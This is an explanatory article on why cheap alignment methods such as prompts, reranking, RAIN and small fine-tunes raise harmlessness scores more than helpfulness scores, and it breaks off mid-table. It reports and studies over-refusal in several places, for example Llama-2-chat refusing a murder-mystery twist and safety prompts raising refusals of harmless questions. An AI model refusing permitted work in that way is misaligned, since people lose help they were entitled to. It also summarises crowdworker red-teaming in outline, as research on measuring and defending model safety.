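# Why light-touch methods raise harmlessness scores far more than helpfulness scores

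## What the two scores measure and what counts as a light-touch method

Developers of language models commonly grade an assistant on helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is how well it does tasks such as answering a question, fixing code or drafting a letter. Harmlessness is how reliably it avoids giving harmful answers, such as instructions for a bomb. Light-touch methods change a model with little work, for instance by placing a few pages of text before every conversation. They often raise its harmlessness score a great deal and its helpfulness score much less. The reason matters because a high harmlessness score could come from good judgement about harm or merely from a habit of refusing requests.

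A program a few lines long, with no language model inside it, could answer every request with the same polite refusal. It would score perfectly on a set of harmful requests and zero on ordinary tasks. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of safe requests to check for this problem. Its main benchmark has 2,635 requests that break the professional codes of finance, law and medicine, and its scale runs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), so refusing everything would get the safest possible score. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, had already noted that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless.

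In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that a harmless assistant should avoid offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuse to aid dangerous acts, and take care when its advice could have serious consequences. A helpful assistant should attempt the task concisely and ask for missing details. Most harmlessness scores measure only whether the assistant refuses to aid dangerous acts, which a program that refuses every request does perfectly.

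### Base models and fully tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the base version of GPT-4 as good at producing text like its training data but not ready to follow instructions. A fully tuned model is a base model that has been through all of its developer's assistant training, which usually uses human or AI feedback. In a common version of that training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

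How much a light-touch method can add depends heavily on the model it starts from. Some experiments begin with a base model that will answer nearly anything, and others with a product that already declines almost every harmful request.

### How researchers make the scores

The two scores usually come from separate sets of requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to ask a model for help with text tasks and pick the better of two answers at each step. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer. This taught models what to avoid but never showed them an excellent reply to a harmful request, and the researchers attribute some of their models' evasiveness to that.

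Recent definitions still keep the two scores separate. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the harmless response rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that did not facilitate the harm. A separate over-refusal rate measures how often the model refuses acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports a safety score and a utility score. The safety score is one minus the share of harmful requests that succeed, and the utility score is measured on benign requests.

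The simplest way to score the answers is a keyword search. Refusals tend to begin with similar words, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives a short list for each model family of the tokens (words or pieces of words) most likely to begin one. Keyword scoring goes wrong when an answer's opening doesn't match its content. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists soft refusals, answers that open with a safety warning and then comply, and partial help as the difficult cases. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

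Judge models, which are language models that mark other models' answers, do better. In the same paper, a judge model and a human agreed closely on 185 answers. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal. But the marks depend heavily on the instructions the judge is given. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), an answer counts as safe if it refuses, redirects or offers only general information. *RAS* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question about whether the answer directly assists with the request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a stricter 1-to-5 scale taken from other work, on which an answer with a disclaimer does not count as a refusal if it still contains useful information. The refusing program gets the best possible mark under all three sets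 of instructions.

A preference model is trained on human choices between answers to give each answer a score, so its scores depend on which choices were in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness choices did far worse than chance on harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Harmlessness data does teach models more than to prefer refusals. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that preference models trained on it were better than helpfulness-trained ones at giving lower scores to answers that look helpful but mislead.

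Human raters can score answers directly or compare answers from two models. Researchers often convert these comparisons into Elo scores, using the rating system from chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The instructions given to raters affect these results too. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They say this is why their helpfulness-only model and their helpful-and-harmless model did not differ more in harmlessness.

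Some helpfulness tests have an answer key, which harmlessness tests mostly lack. Politeness doesn't raise the score on a multiple-choice exam or a programming task with automatic tests. When people rate quality instead, they disagree a good deal. Two annotators for *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of refusals informed by psychology, agreed on whether an answer was a refusal (kappa 0.85) but only weakly on whether it was relevant (0.29). So a modest gain in rated quality is harder to detect than an equal gain in refusals.

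OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores safety and helpfulness separately and rates helpfulness from 1 to 4 even when the request is malicious. An answer that gives no direct help but offers safety education or explains the risks earns a 2. Among safe answers to malicious requests, those from a model trained to give the most useful safe reply scored more than a full point higher on helpfulness than those from a model trained to refuse. The two models were similarly safe, so they would get about the same score on an ordinary harmlessness measure.

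### The four light-touch methods

A light-touch method is a cheap change to a model's behaviour. Four kinds appear in the experiments:

- A prompt is text placed before the user's request, with instructions or sample conversations for the model to continue. The one that Askell and colleagues wrote runs to 4,600 words and contains fourteen invented conversations.
- Reranking means drawing several answers from the model and keeping the ones that score best on some measure. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, drew sixteen and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful.
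- Steering adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between reading a request and producing an answer). Researchers can find such a direction by comparing the activations for harmful requests with those for harmless ones.
- A small fine-tune continues the model's training on about a thousand examples or fewer. Unlike the other methods, it changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that training sets.

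Reranking is light-touch only in that it leaves the answering model unchanged. It still relies on a preference model trained on a large number of human comparisons, and the answering model has to generate sixteen attempts at every reply.

### Three yardsticks for a gain

Suppose a score starts at B for the base model, reaches L with the light-touch method and T with full tuning, and has a maximum of M. There are three natural ways to state the gain:

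- raw points = L − B
- share of headroom closed = (L − B) / (M − B)
- share of tuned gain recovered = (L − B) / (T − B)

The headroom formula comes from research on teaching methods. Hake (1998) used it in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* to compare 62 introductory physics courses whose students began with very different knowledge. The last formula follows the "performance gap recovered" of Burns and colleagues, who measured the gain from training a strong model with a weak model as its teacher, as a fraction of the gain from training it on correct labels.

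An invented example, with both scores out of 100, shows how much hangs on the choice:

| | Base model | With light-touch method | Fully tuned | Raw points | Headroom closed | Tuned gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 30 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 43% | 75% |
| Helpfulness | 60 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 50% | 67% |

Harmlessness scores rose more than helpfulness scores, both in raw points and relative to full tuning. Helpfulness rose more as a share of the possible improvement, because it had less room to improve.

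A real gain can also look small in percentage points but large as a share of the possible improvement. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the standing instructions of its consumer app, the harmless response rate was 94.67% without them and 99.53% with them. That gain is under five points but 91% of the possible improvement. Over-refusal rose from 0% to 0.34%. It could not have improved, because the model already answered every acceptable request in that test without the instructions.

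Ten points on a refusal rate are not comparable to ten points on an exam. Headroom can't be computed for Elo scores, because they have no maximum. It may also overcorrect. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) concluded that the formula favours groups of students who start higher. If the same holds for models, headroom would tend to overstate gains on whichever score began higher, often helpfulness, and a harmlessness lead that remains after the adjustment would deserve more trust. The share of tuned gain breaks down when full tuning barely moves a score or lowers it. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that full training lowered small models' results on standard language tests, though it improved those of large ones.

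### Five explanations for the gap

Apologies, disclaimers and hedges may raise an answer's harmlessness score whatever else the answer contains. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for preference models, found that strong models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank low on harmlessness. It observed that helpfulness favours detailed answers, while harmlessness favours refusals. To test whether style affects the score, one can change an answer's wording, keep its substance, and see whether the score changes.

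*Refusing is an easy task.* The same sentence can answer every harmful request, while each ordinary task needs its own answer. Bai and colleagues thought a reply like "I can't answer that" would probably earn a very good score on their harmful requests, and they expected this to be easier to learn than helpfulness. If they were right, harmlessness should have less of an advantage when a good score requires a reply fitted to the particular request, as it does on OpenAI's 1-to-4 scale.

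The model may already recognise harmful requests before anyone applies the method, so that the method only has to connect recognition to refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo-3 knows more about harm than it uses when refusing. The experimenters altered a growing number of the model's internal directions. The effect on its refusals tracked the effect on its own judgements of harm up to about 0.25, then stopped growing. Existing ability cannot explain the whole difference between the scores, however, because base models also have a great deal of unused skill at ordinary tasks, which was the premise of the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

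Distinguishing this explanation from the previous one requires testing the model on harmless requests too. A method that only makes refusal more common will raise refusals on all requests. If refusals rise on harmful requests but stay the same on harmless ones that resemble them, the model must be distinguishing between the two. Testing its recognition of harmful requests before applying the method would show whether it could already do so.

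Harmlessness started lower, and a score of 30 has more room to rise than a score of 60. If the gap between the two gains is large in raw points but disappears when each gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement, the lower start is enough to explain it. A cleaner test would compare gains on harmful requests and ordinary tasks where the model began with equal scores.

Harmlessness may rise most because the method was aimed at it, as when someone reranks by harmlessness, steers towards refusal or trains on safety examples. Researchers can check this by aiming the same method at helpfulness, with the same number of examples or samples, and comparing the gains. They can also test a method that isn't aimed specifically at harm. The prompt by Askell and colleagues comes close, because its fourteen conversations show a polite, helpful and accurate assistant and none contains a refusal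 to help with something dangerous.

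## Prompts with a few example conversations

The simplest light-touch method is a prompt. In 2021 Askell and colleagues tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters (weights) with a prompt containing fourteen invented conversations. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt before any of the tests existed, and they did not try to tune it for high scores.

The team then wrote about fifty test questions each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and about fifty more for other behaviour. Every question came with two answers, and a model scored a point if it rated the better one higher. The rating was log [P(a|q) / P(a)], which measures how much more likely the answer a becomes given the question q. The team used this ratio because plain probability works badly when the answers differ greatly in length.

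The prompt improved accuracy, and larger models benefited more. Models scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation. The harmlessness score rose too, although none of the fourteen conversations shows a refusal. Apparently a prompt that describes a polite, accurate assistant also makes careful answers to dangerous requests more likely, even if it doesn't specifically target harmlessness.

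The experiment doesn't show which score rose more. The researchers published the category results only as curves, and fifty questions give a standard error of six or seven percentage points. The test was also easier than real use, because a model only had to prefer a good answer, not write one.

A second harm test did use the models' own writing. The researchers gave each model 1,000 opening phrases, half of them toxic, and ran an automatic toxicity detector over the continuations. The prompt lowered toxicity, but the researchers had also asked the prompted models, and not the base models, for a "non-toxic" ending. Some prompted models also wrote the user's reply, typically a cheerful thank-you. Leaving those replies in was only a change of surface style, but it lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt itself did, so the researchers blocked them.

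For helpfulness, the prompt made small models worse at two programming tests and made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at them. It slightly lowered scores on a word-prediction test. People also compared the models in conversation, but never with an unprompted base model, which would not have kept to the dialogue format. There is therefore no measure of how much more helpful people found the assistant because of the prompt.

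### Training the prompt into the weights

A long prompt takes up room in the model's limited input and adds computation to every request. Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would avoid this, but it doesn't have the same effect as including the prompt in the input. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that counts from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on it predicts more text of that kind, which need not begin with 64.

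Their alternative, context distillation, trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. The original model reads the prompt C and then a passage of ordinary text X, and its predictions for X become the target. The copy sees only X and learns to match those predictions. The quantity it minimises is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of predictions is from the first.

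The copy did about as well as the prompted model on many of the tests. Paid raters preferred the prompted version only slightly, about 53% of the time. The procedure needs no human ratings and no examples of harmful requests, so any harmlessness it adds must come from the prompt and what the base model had already learned.

### URIAL

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest numbers for prompting. It tested a method called URIAL on base models including Meta's Llama-2. URIAL is a system prompt (standing instructions) followed by three sample questions with answers, 671 words in all. The instructions call the model a "helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", forbid harmful, dangerous or illegal content even where it might be helpful, and allow the model to decline controversial topics.

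In one of the three examples, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the sample answer is a sympathetic refusal that suggests talking to someone. The other two questions are how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights and what the common types of renewable energy are. The researchers rewrote the answers in the style of a commercial chatbot, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where appropriate and a closing summary. Unlike the 2021 prompt, URIAL is openly aimed at harmlessness.

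The test set had 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 marked the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, while ChatGPT marked the harmful set from 1 to 5 on safety. A point from one judge model need not be worth a point from the other. These were the scores for the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters:

| Llama-2-7b with | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
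| A bare question-and-answer template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Examples retrieved for their similarity to the request | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Full tuning (Llama-2-7b-chat) | 4.10 | 5.00 |

The retrieved examples came from a pool of 800,000 question-and-answer pairs, and nobody had picked them for safety. They raised helpfulness by 0.93 and safety by 0.60, the reverse of the usual gap. URIAL beat them by only 0.24 on helpfulness but by 2.12 on safety. In this experiment, the large safety lead appeared when the prompt included text about safety, as one would expect if the method's aim explains the gap.

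The results of going from three examples to eight fit the same explanation. The five added examples covered mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and one more safety case. The safety score rose by 0.68, while the scores for helpfulness and the other four qualities fell.

The Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters needed only one example, about renewable energy. Its helpfulness rose from 3.70 to 4.60 and its safety from 1.50 to 4.88. The system prompt still banned harmful content, so the example may not be what taught the model to refuse.

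### The 7b scores on three yardsticks

With three examples, helpfulness rose from 3.05 to 4.22, a gain of 1.17 points out of a possible 1.95. The fully tuned model gained 1.05. Safety rose from 1.57 to 4.29, a gain of 2.72 points out of a possible 3.43, and the tuned model gained all 3.43.

| | Raw points | Headroom closed | Tuned gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, three examples | 1.17 | 60% | 111% |
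| Safety, three examples | 2.72 | 79% | 79% |
| Helpfulness, eight examples | 1.03 | 53% | 98% |
| Safety, eight examples | 3.40 | 99% | 99% |

With three examples in the prompt, safety leads helpfulness by a wide margin in raw points gained and by a smaller one in the share of headroom closed, but it trails in the share of the tuned model's gain recovered. The order reverses because of how the tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, scored. It got a perfect 5.00 on safety, so the share of headroom closed and the share of tuned gain recovered are the same for safety. On helpfulness it reached only 4.10, closing 54% of the headroom, so its helpfulness gain is easier to beat.

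The result depends on which tuned model is used for comparison. Vicuna-7b, which other developers built on the same base model, scored 4.43 on helpfulness and 4.60 on safety in the same test. Measured against Vicuna, URIAL with three examples recovers 85% of the helpfulness gain and 90% of the safety gain, so safety is ahead again. Llama-2-chat had gone through heavy safety training, and Lin and colleagues found its 70b version refusing to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The 111% figure is therefore due in large part to Llama-2-chat's caution. Measured by headroom, which is the better guide here, the lower starting score explains part of safety's lead but not all of it.

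### Which part of the prompt raises which score

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, took URIAL apart. They ran Llama-2 with each combination of its parts on 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge both sets, which removes the worry about two different judges. The results for the 7b model were:

| Text given to Llama-2-7b | Helpfulness | Safety |
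|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.61 | 2.12 |
| Request with markers for question and answer | 2.68 | 1.47 |
| Markers and system prompt | 3.34 | 3.19 |
| Markers and three examples | 4.29 | 4.75 |
| Markers, system prompt and three examples | 4.05 | 4.97 |

The markers alone made the model more helpful but less safe, and the same happened at 13b and 70b. A base model given a request without them tends to produce repetitive nonsense, which is useless but mostly harmless. Once the markers get it to answer questions, it answers harmful ones too. The harmlessness score therefore starts low partly because of the markers that make a base model usable at all.

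The starting point greatly affects the size of the gap. The whole URIAL prompt added 1.37 points of helpfulness and 3.50 of safety when measured from the template, but 2.44 and 2.85 when measured from the bare request. Even from the bare request, safety achieved more of its possible improvement, 99% compared with 72% for helpfulness, but anyone quoting raw points should say which starting point they used.

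The system prompt mainly improves safety. Without examples, it raised safety by 1.72 points and helpfulness by 0.66. When added to the examples, it raised safety by another 0.22 but lowered helpfulness by 0.24. The 13b model also gained safety and lost helpfulness, by smaller amounts, while at 70b both scores rose slightly.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the examples matters. They kept URIAL's three questions but replaced the answers with ones written by GPT-4. For the 13b model, safety fell from 4.95 to 3.84, a drop of 1.11 points, while helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.41 to 4.47. Safety fell by 1.47 points for the 7b model but by only 0.08 for the 70b model.

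Both versions of the torture answer begin with an apology, and neither helps with torture. URIAL's answer then says, "However, I cannot assist with that request," while GPT-4's explains why revenge is unwise and goes straight to advice. The researchers guessed that the explicit refusal accounted for URIAL's higher safety scores, and tested this by inserting the sentence into GPT-4's answer. Safety rose from 3.84 to 4.36 in the 13b model, recovering about half of the loss, and from 3.50 to 3.88 in the 7b model, recovering about a quarter.

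The marks suggest that the model's behaviour changed as well as its surface style. Of the 7b model's 100 answers to harmful requests, 32 got the lowest possible mark with GPT-4's examples and none did with URIAL's. A judge would be unlikely to mark so many answers that harshly just because they lacked a phrase it favours.

In *RIDE* (2025), Hua, Qu and colleagues measured the effect of a single example on a model without assistant training. They picked the twenty ordinary examples and the twenty refusals that had raised scores most, and had GPT-4o rewrite each in several styles. An ordinary example in its original wording raised helpfulness by 0.26 points on average and safety by 0.08. After a rewrite that made it longer, friendlier and more clearly structured, the helpfulness gain grew to 1.69 points, but the safety gain grew to only 0.14.

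A refusal raised safety by 1.93 points in its original wording and by 2.19 after GPT-4o rewrote it to decline first and then offer useful advice. The long and friendly rewrite raised safety by only 0.31. These figures also provide a rough test of whether the gap between safety and helpfulness gains depends on what the examples target. The best example for helpfulness raised helpfulness by 1.69 points, and the best one for safety raised safety by 2.19. That gap is much smaller than the one in URIAL's scores, where a large part of the prompt dealt with safety.

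### Harder tests of helpfulness

URIAL's helpfulness scores look less impressive on more demanding tests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50, while the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 averaged 8.99. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, against 8.74 for its tuned version. Most of the shortfall was in the second turn, which URIAL's single-turn examples don't demonstrate. Adding second turns to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

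Part of URIAL's apparent gain came from its decoding settings, which always pick the most likely next token and penalise repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 already scored 6.52 on first turns. URIAL raised this to 6.99, and the tuned version scored 8.06. The examples therefore closed only about a third of the gap between that baseline and the tuned version. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives a similar result.

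Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's written rules made no real difference to MT-Bench scores, with or without the examples, but Huang's team found that the rules alone greatly improved safety. A model can apply a sentence forbidding dangerous content to nearly every harmful request, but it gets very little guidance from "Answer as helpfully as possible" when someone wants a program fixed.

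The result is starker on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer followed instructions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the 7b base model averaged 26.5%, URIAL lowered that to 20.6%, and the tuned model scored 41.5%. At 70b, the base model averaged 30.9%, URIAL 31.1%, and the tuned model 45.5%. URIAL recovered none of the gain from tuning at 7b and almost none at 70b, although GPT-4 had rated its answers as more helpful than the tuned model's.

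Full tuning didn't always do better. On a test of factual questions, URIAL kept the 7b model at 27.5%, while full tuning lowered it to 18.6%. At 70b, URIAL also did better on a test of using software tools. But the comparison with harmlessness is uneven in any case, because neither team made the safety test correspondingly harder. A model that politely declines 200 blunt requests may do worse when people try to trick it, as Ganguli and colleagues did with the 2021 prompt.

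### Safety prompts and the recognition of harm

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a safety prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or simply makes it more likely to refuse. They studied eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. Then they looked at each model's internal activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer.

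Without a safety prompt, a straight line through a two-dimensional plot of the activations separated most harmful questions from most harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in much the same direction, towards the region where the model tends to refuse, but didn't make them noticeably easier to tell apart. This is good evidence that the ability to distinguish them was already there, at least in models with some assistant training. The researchers left out base models.

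The behaviour was more selective than that description suggests. Averaged over the eight models, Meta's official safety prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 37% to 5% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 8%. Llama-2-chat already refused every harmful question, so the prompt only raised its refusals of harmless ones, from 4% to 21%.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, explains how a general push towards refusal can have such uneven effects. Suppose that every request produces some level of suspicion in the model, which refuses whenever the level passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

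- d′ = z(H) − z(F), how well refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], how high the threshold is

H is the refusal rate on harmful requests, F is the refusal rate on safe ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. When the threshold is lowered, the model refuses many harmful requests that were just below it and only a few more safe ones, even though it is no better at telling them apart.

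Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to 13 models, most of them far newer than Llama-2. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. All 13 models had a lower threshold under the prompts that stressed refusal (average c of 0.30) than under those that stressed answering (0.55). The priority had a much weaker and less consistent effect on d′. More explicit instructions also lowered the threshold but had no significant effect on d′.

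The study's averages show how this can produce the familiar gap. If d′ stays at 2.36, roughly its average in the study, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. An ordinary harmlessness score would rise by eight points, though the model is no better at recognising harm.

The evidence is thinner for the newest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten open models. They also count a safe partial answer as a failure to refuse, so a prompt that taught a model to give better partial answers would not improve its score. One human checker agreed with the automatic labels on 69% of a sample from these three models, and most of the disagreements were about safe partial answers.

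The first words of a reply can be enough to make a base model refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an experiment on Olmo-3-7B with requests that are unsafe or merely sound unsafe. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" led the model to refuse both kinds, including a harmless question about how to stop a Python program. When the answer began with "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% of replies to unsafe requests were harmful, compared with 0.2% when the spacing and punctuation around "Okay" were different.

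## Choosing the least harmful of several answers

A prompt changes which answers a model is likely to give, while reranking only selects among them. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two methods by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. They paid 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts. Most were conversations of one to four turns on a topic the worker chose. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4.

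The workers faced one of four kinds of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), and didn't know which:

- The plain model was a base model with one sample conversation in front of it, enough to make it reply like an assistant.
- The prompted model had the fourteen conversations of the 2021 prompt.
- The reranked model was the prompted model plus a preference model, which picked the two least harmful of sixteen answers.
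- The fully tuned model was the prompted model after further training with the same preference model.

The reranked model was the hardest to attack. The fully tuned model's harmlessness score improved with size and matched the reranked model's at 52 billion parameters, so at that size choosing among sixteen answers raised the score as much as training did. The reranked model's answers all came from the prompted model, so selection alone accounts for the difference between the reranked and prompted models.

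Part of this result is circular, because the preference model that chose the answers also scored their harmlessness. The workers' ratings avoid that problem and also favour the reranked model, but they are rough. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

The researchers suspected that the reranked model was harmless mainly because it was evasive. They didn't measure how helpful it was, so the study shows a large gain in harmlessness but not how much helpfulness was lost, if any. In one conversation, the reranked model still answered a harmful question and began to object only as the requests got worse.

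### Fixed tests and persistent people

The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one, although the same prompt had lowered toxicity on fixed tests in 2021. At 52 billion parameters, its harmlessness score was slightly worse than the plain model's. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised, and suggested that the fixed tests were less adversarial than a person in conversation.

Persistence alone could explain much of this. Suppose a model answers harmfully 40% of the time and a prompt cuts that to 20%. A fixed test with one answer per question would show half as much harm. But a worker who sees two answers at each of four turns sees eight answers in total. If the answers are independent, at least one will be harmful 98% of the time without the prompt and 83% of the time with it. Real workers can also change their approach when an attempt fails.

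The two experiments differed in other ways, though. The plain model of 2022 had a sample conversation, while the base models of 2021 had none. In the toxicity test, only the prompted models were asked for a non-toxic ending. And a toxicity detector measures offensive language, whereas many of the workers tried to get help with things like lying and cheating. The contradiction therefore doesn't prove that prompts stop working under attack, but it does make a good score on a fixed list of requests weak evidence about what a determined person could get. This applies to URIAL's 200 harmful requests too.

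### The arithmetic of selection

If a model gives a harmless answer to a certain request with probability p, the chance that n independent answers include at least one harmless answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per answer | 16 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 39% |

Sixteen draws almost always include a fairly common behaviour, but they are much less likely to include a rare one. Ganguli and colleagues showed their workers two answers, so both had to be harmless. If each draw has a 20% chance of being harmless, sixteen draws include at least two harmless answers 86% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they do so only 1% of the time.

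Choosing among several answers favours harmlessness if the model already refuses now and then. Any refusal will do, so every way of declining adds to the chance of drawing a harmless answer. A hard maths problem usually has one right answer, which the model may reach only rarely. Selection also can't produce an answer the model never writes.

The formula holds for one request at a time. For a whole test, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems, where k is the number of answers. This average can be far lower than the result of putting the average p into the formula. If p is 0.4 for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average p is 0.2, which would give a 97% success rate with sixteen answers, but only half the requests succeed.

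The selector must also recognise the good answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation–verification gap as the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples, minus the share on which the selector picks a correct one. Only a perfect selector closes this gap. A selector that does no better than chance leaves the score the same as with a single sample.

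### RAIN

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had base models judge their own answers while still writing them. The method needs no preference model and no training. It works as follows:

1. The model generates several possible continuations of the text so far, each a short run of tokens.
2. The search follows the continuation with the highest value of v + c·p·√N / (1 + n). Here v is the continuation's average score so far, p is the probability the model gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for it and its alternatives. The constant c, which the researchers set to 2, controls how far the search favours continuations it has rarely tried.
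3. The model reads the result and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the assistant's response is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The method swaps the two options and averages the scores, in case the model leans towards option A.
4. The new score updates v for each fragment on the path, and to a lesser degree for alternatives with a similar meaning.
5. The search rewinds to where it started and tries again. After enough rounds it keeps the continuation it has visited most and repeats the process from there.

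GPT-4 judged the answers to sensitive questions from Anthropic's data. The models were Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2, without assistant training:

| Base model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Harmless, one draw | Harmless, own pick of 500 | Harmless, RAIN | Headroom closed by RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 14% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 29% |
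| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | not reported | 98.3% | 81% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 83% |

The 7B models had at least about as much room to improve as the 30B model, yet they improved far less. Their low starting scores didn't help, because they could barely distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

The results for 500 draws support the same point. LLaMA 7B's score stayed at 64.4% when it picked from 500 answers. Its self-evaluation was right 52% of the time, close to a coin toss, and random picks would leave the score unchanged. This is a simpler explanation than the one Li and colleagues gave, which was that there are too many possible texts to search at random. The 30B model gained 5.9 points from picking among 500 answers and 14.8 from RAIN, which can abandon a bad answer after a few words. RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation, while the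 repeated draws took 500 times as long.

However, a model's accuracy at judging harm doesn't fully explain its gains. LLaMA-2 13B judged harm correctly only 61% of the time but achieved nearly as much of its possible improvement as LLaMA 30B, and human raters found a similar gain. Even LLaMA-2 7B gained 5.4 points with 52% accuracy. RAIN averages many judgements, so judgements only slightly better than chance may still improve its answers.

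Helpfulness held steady in the larger models and fell slightly in the smaller ones. The self-evaluation question covered only harm, so it couldn't improve helpfulness. With RAIN, a model asked how to crash a plane into a skyscraper replied only that it couldn't answer.

The researchers also tried other targets by changing the question. When they asked whether a film review was positive, the share of positive reviews from LLaMA 7B rose from 62.1% to 82.1%. The same model had gained only 4.9 points on harmlessness from almost the same starting score, presumably because a small model can classify the sentiment of a review more accurately than the harm in an answer. A question about truthfulness raised the share of truthful answers from the fully tuned LLaMA-2-chat 13B from 69.2% to 74.1%. The gain from RAIN probably depends on what the model can recognise, and the method doesn't seem to favour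 harmlessness as such.

### Selecting for both scores

More recent experiments have selected answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested two selection rules. One subtracts a penalty for harm from each answer's helpfulness score and picks the answer with the highest result. The other discards every answer that exceeds a fixed limit on harm and picks the most helpful of the rest. They tested the rules on Alpaca-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not for safety, and on Beaver-7B, which had been trained for both.

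| Model and selection rule | Helpfulness score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, one answer | 6.15 | 29.5% |
| Best of 200, penalty | 5.25 | 54.2% |
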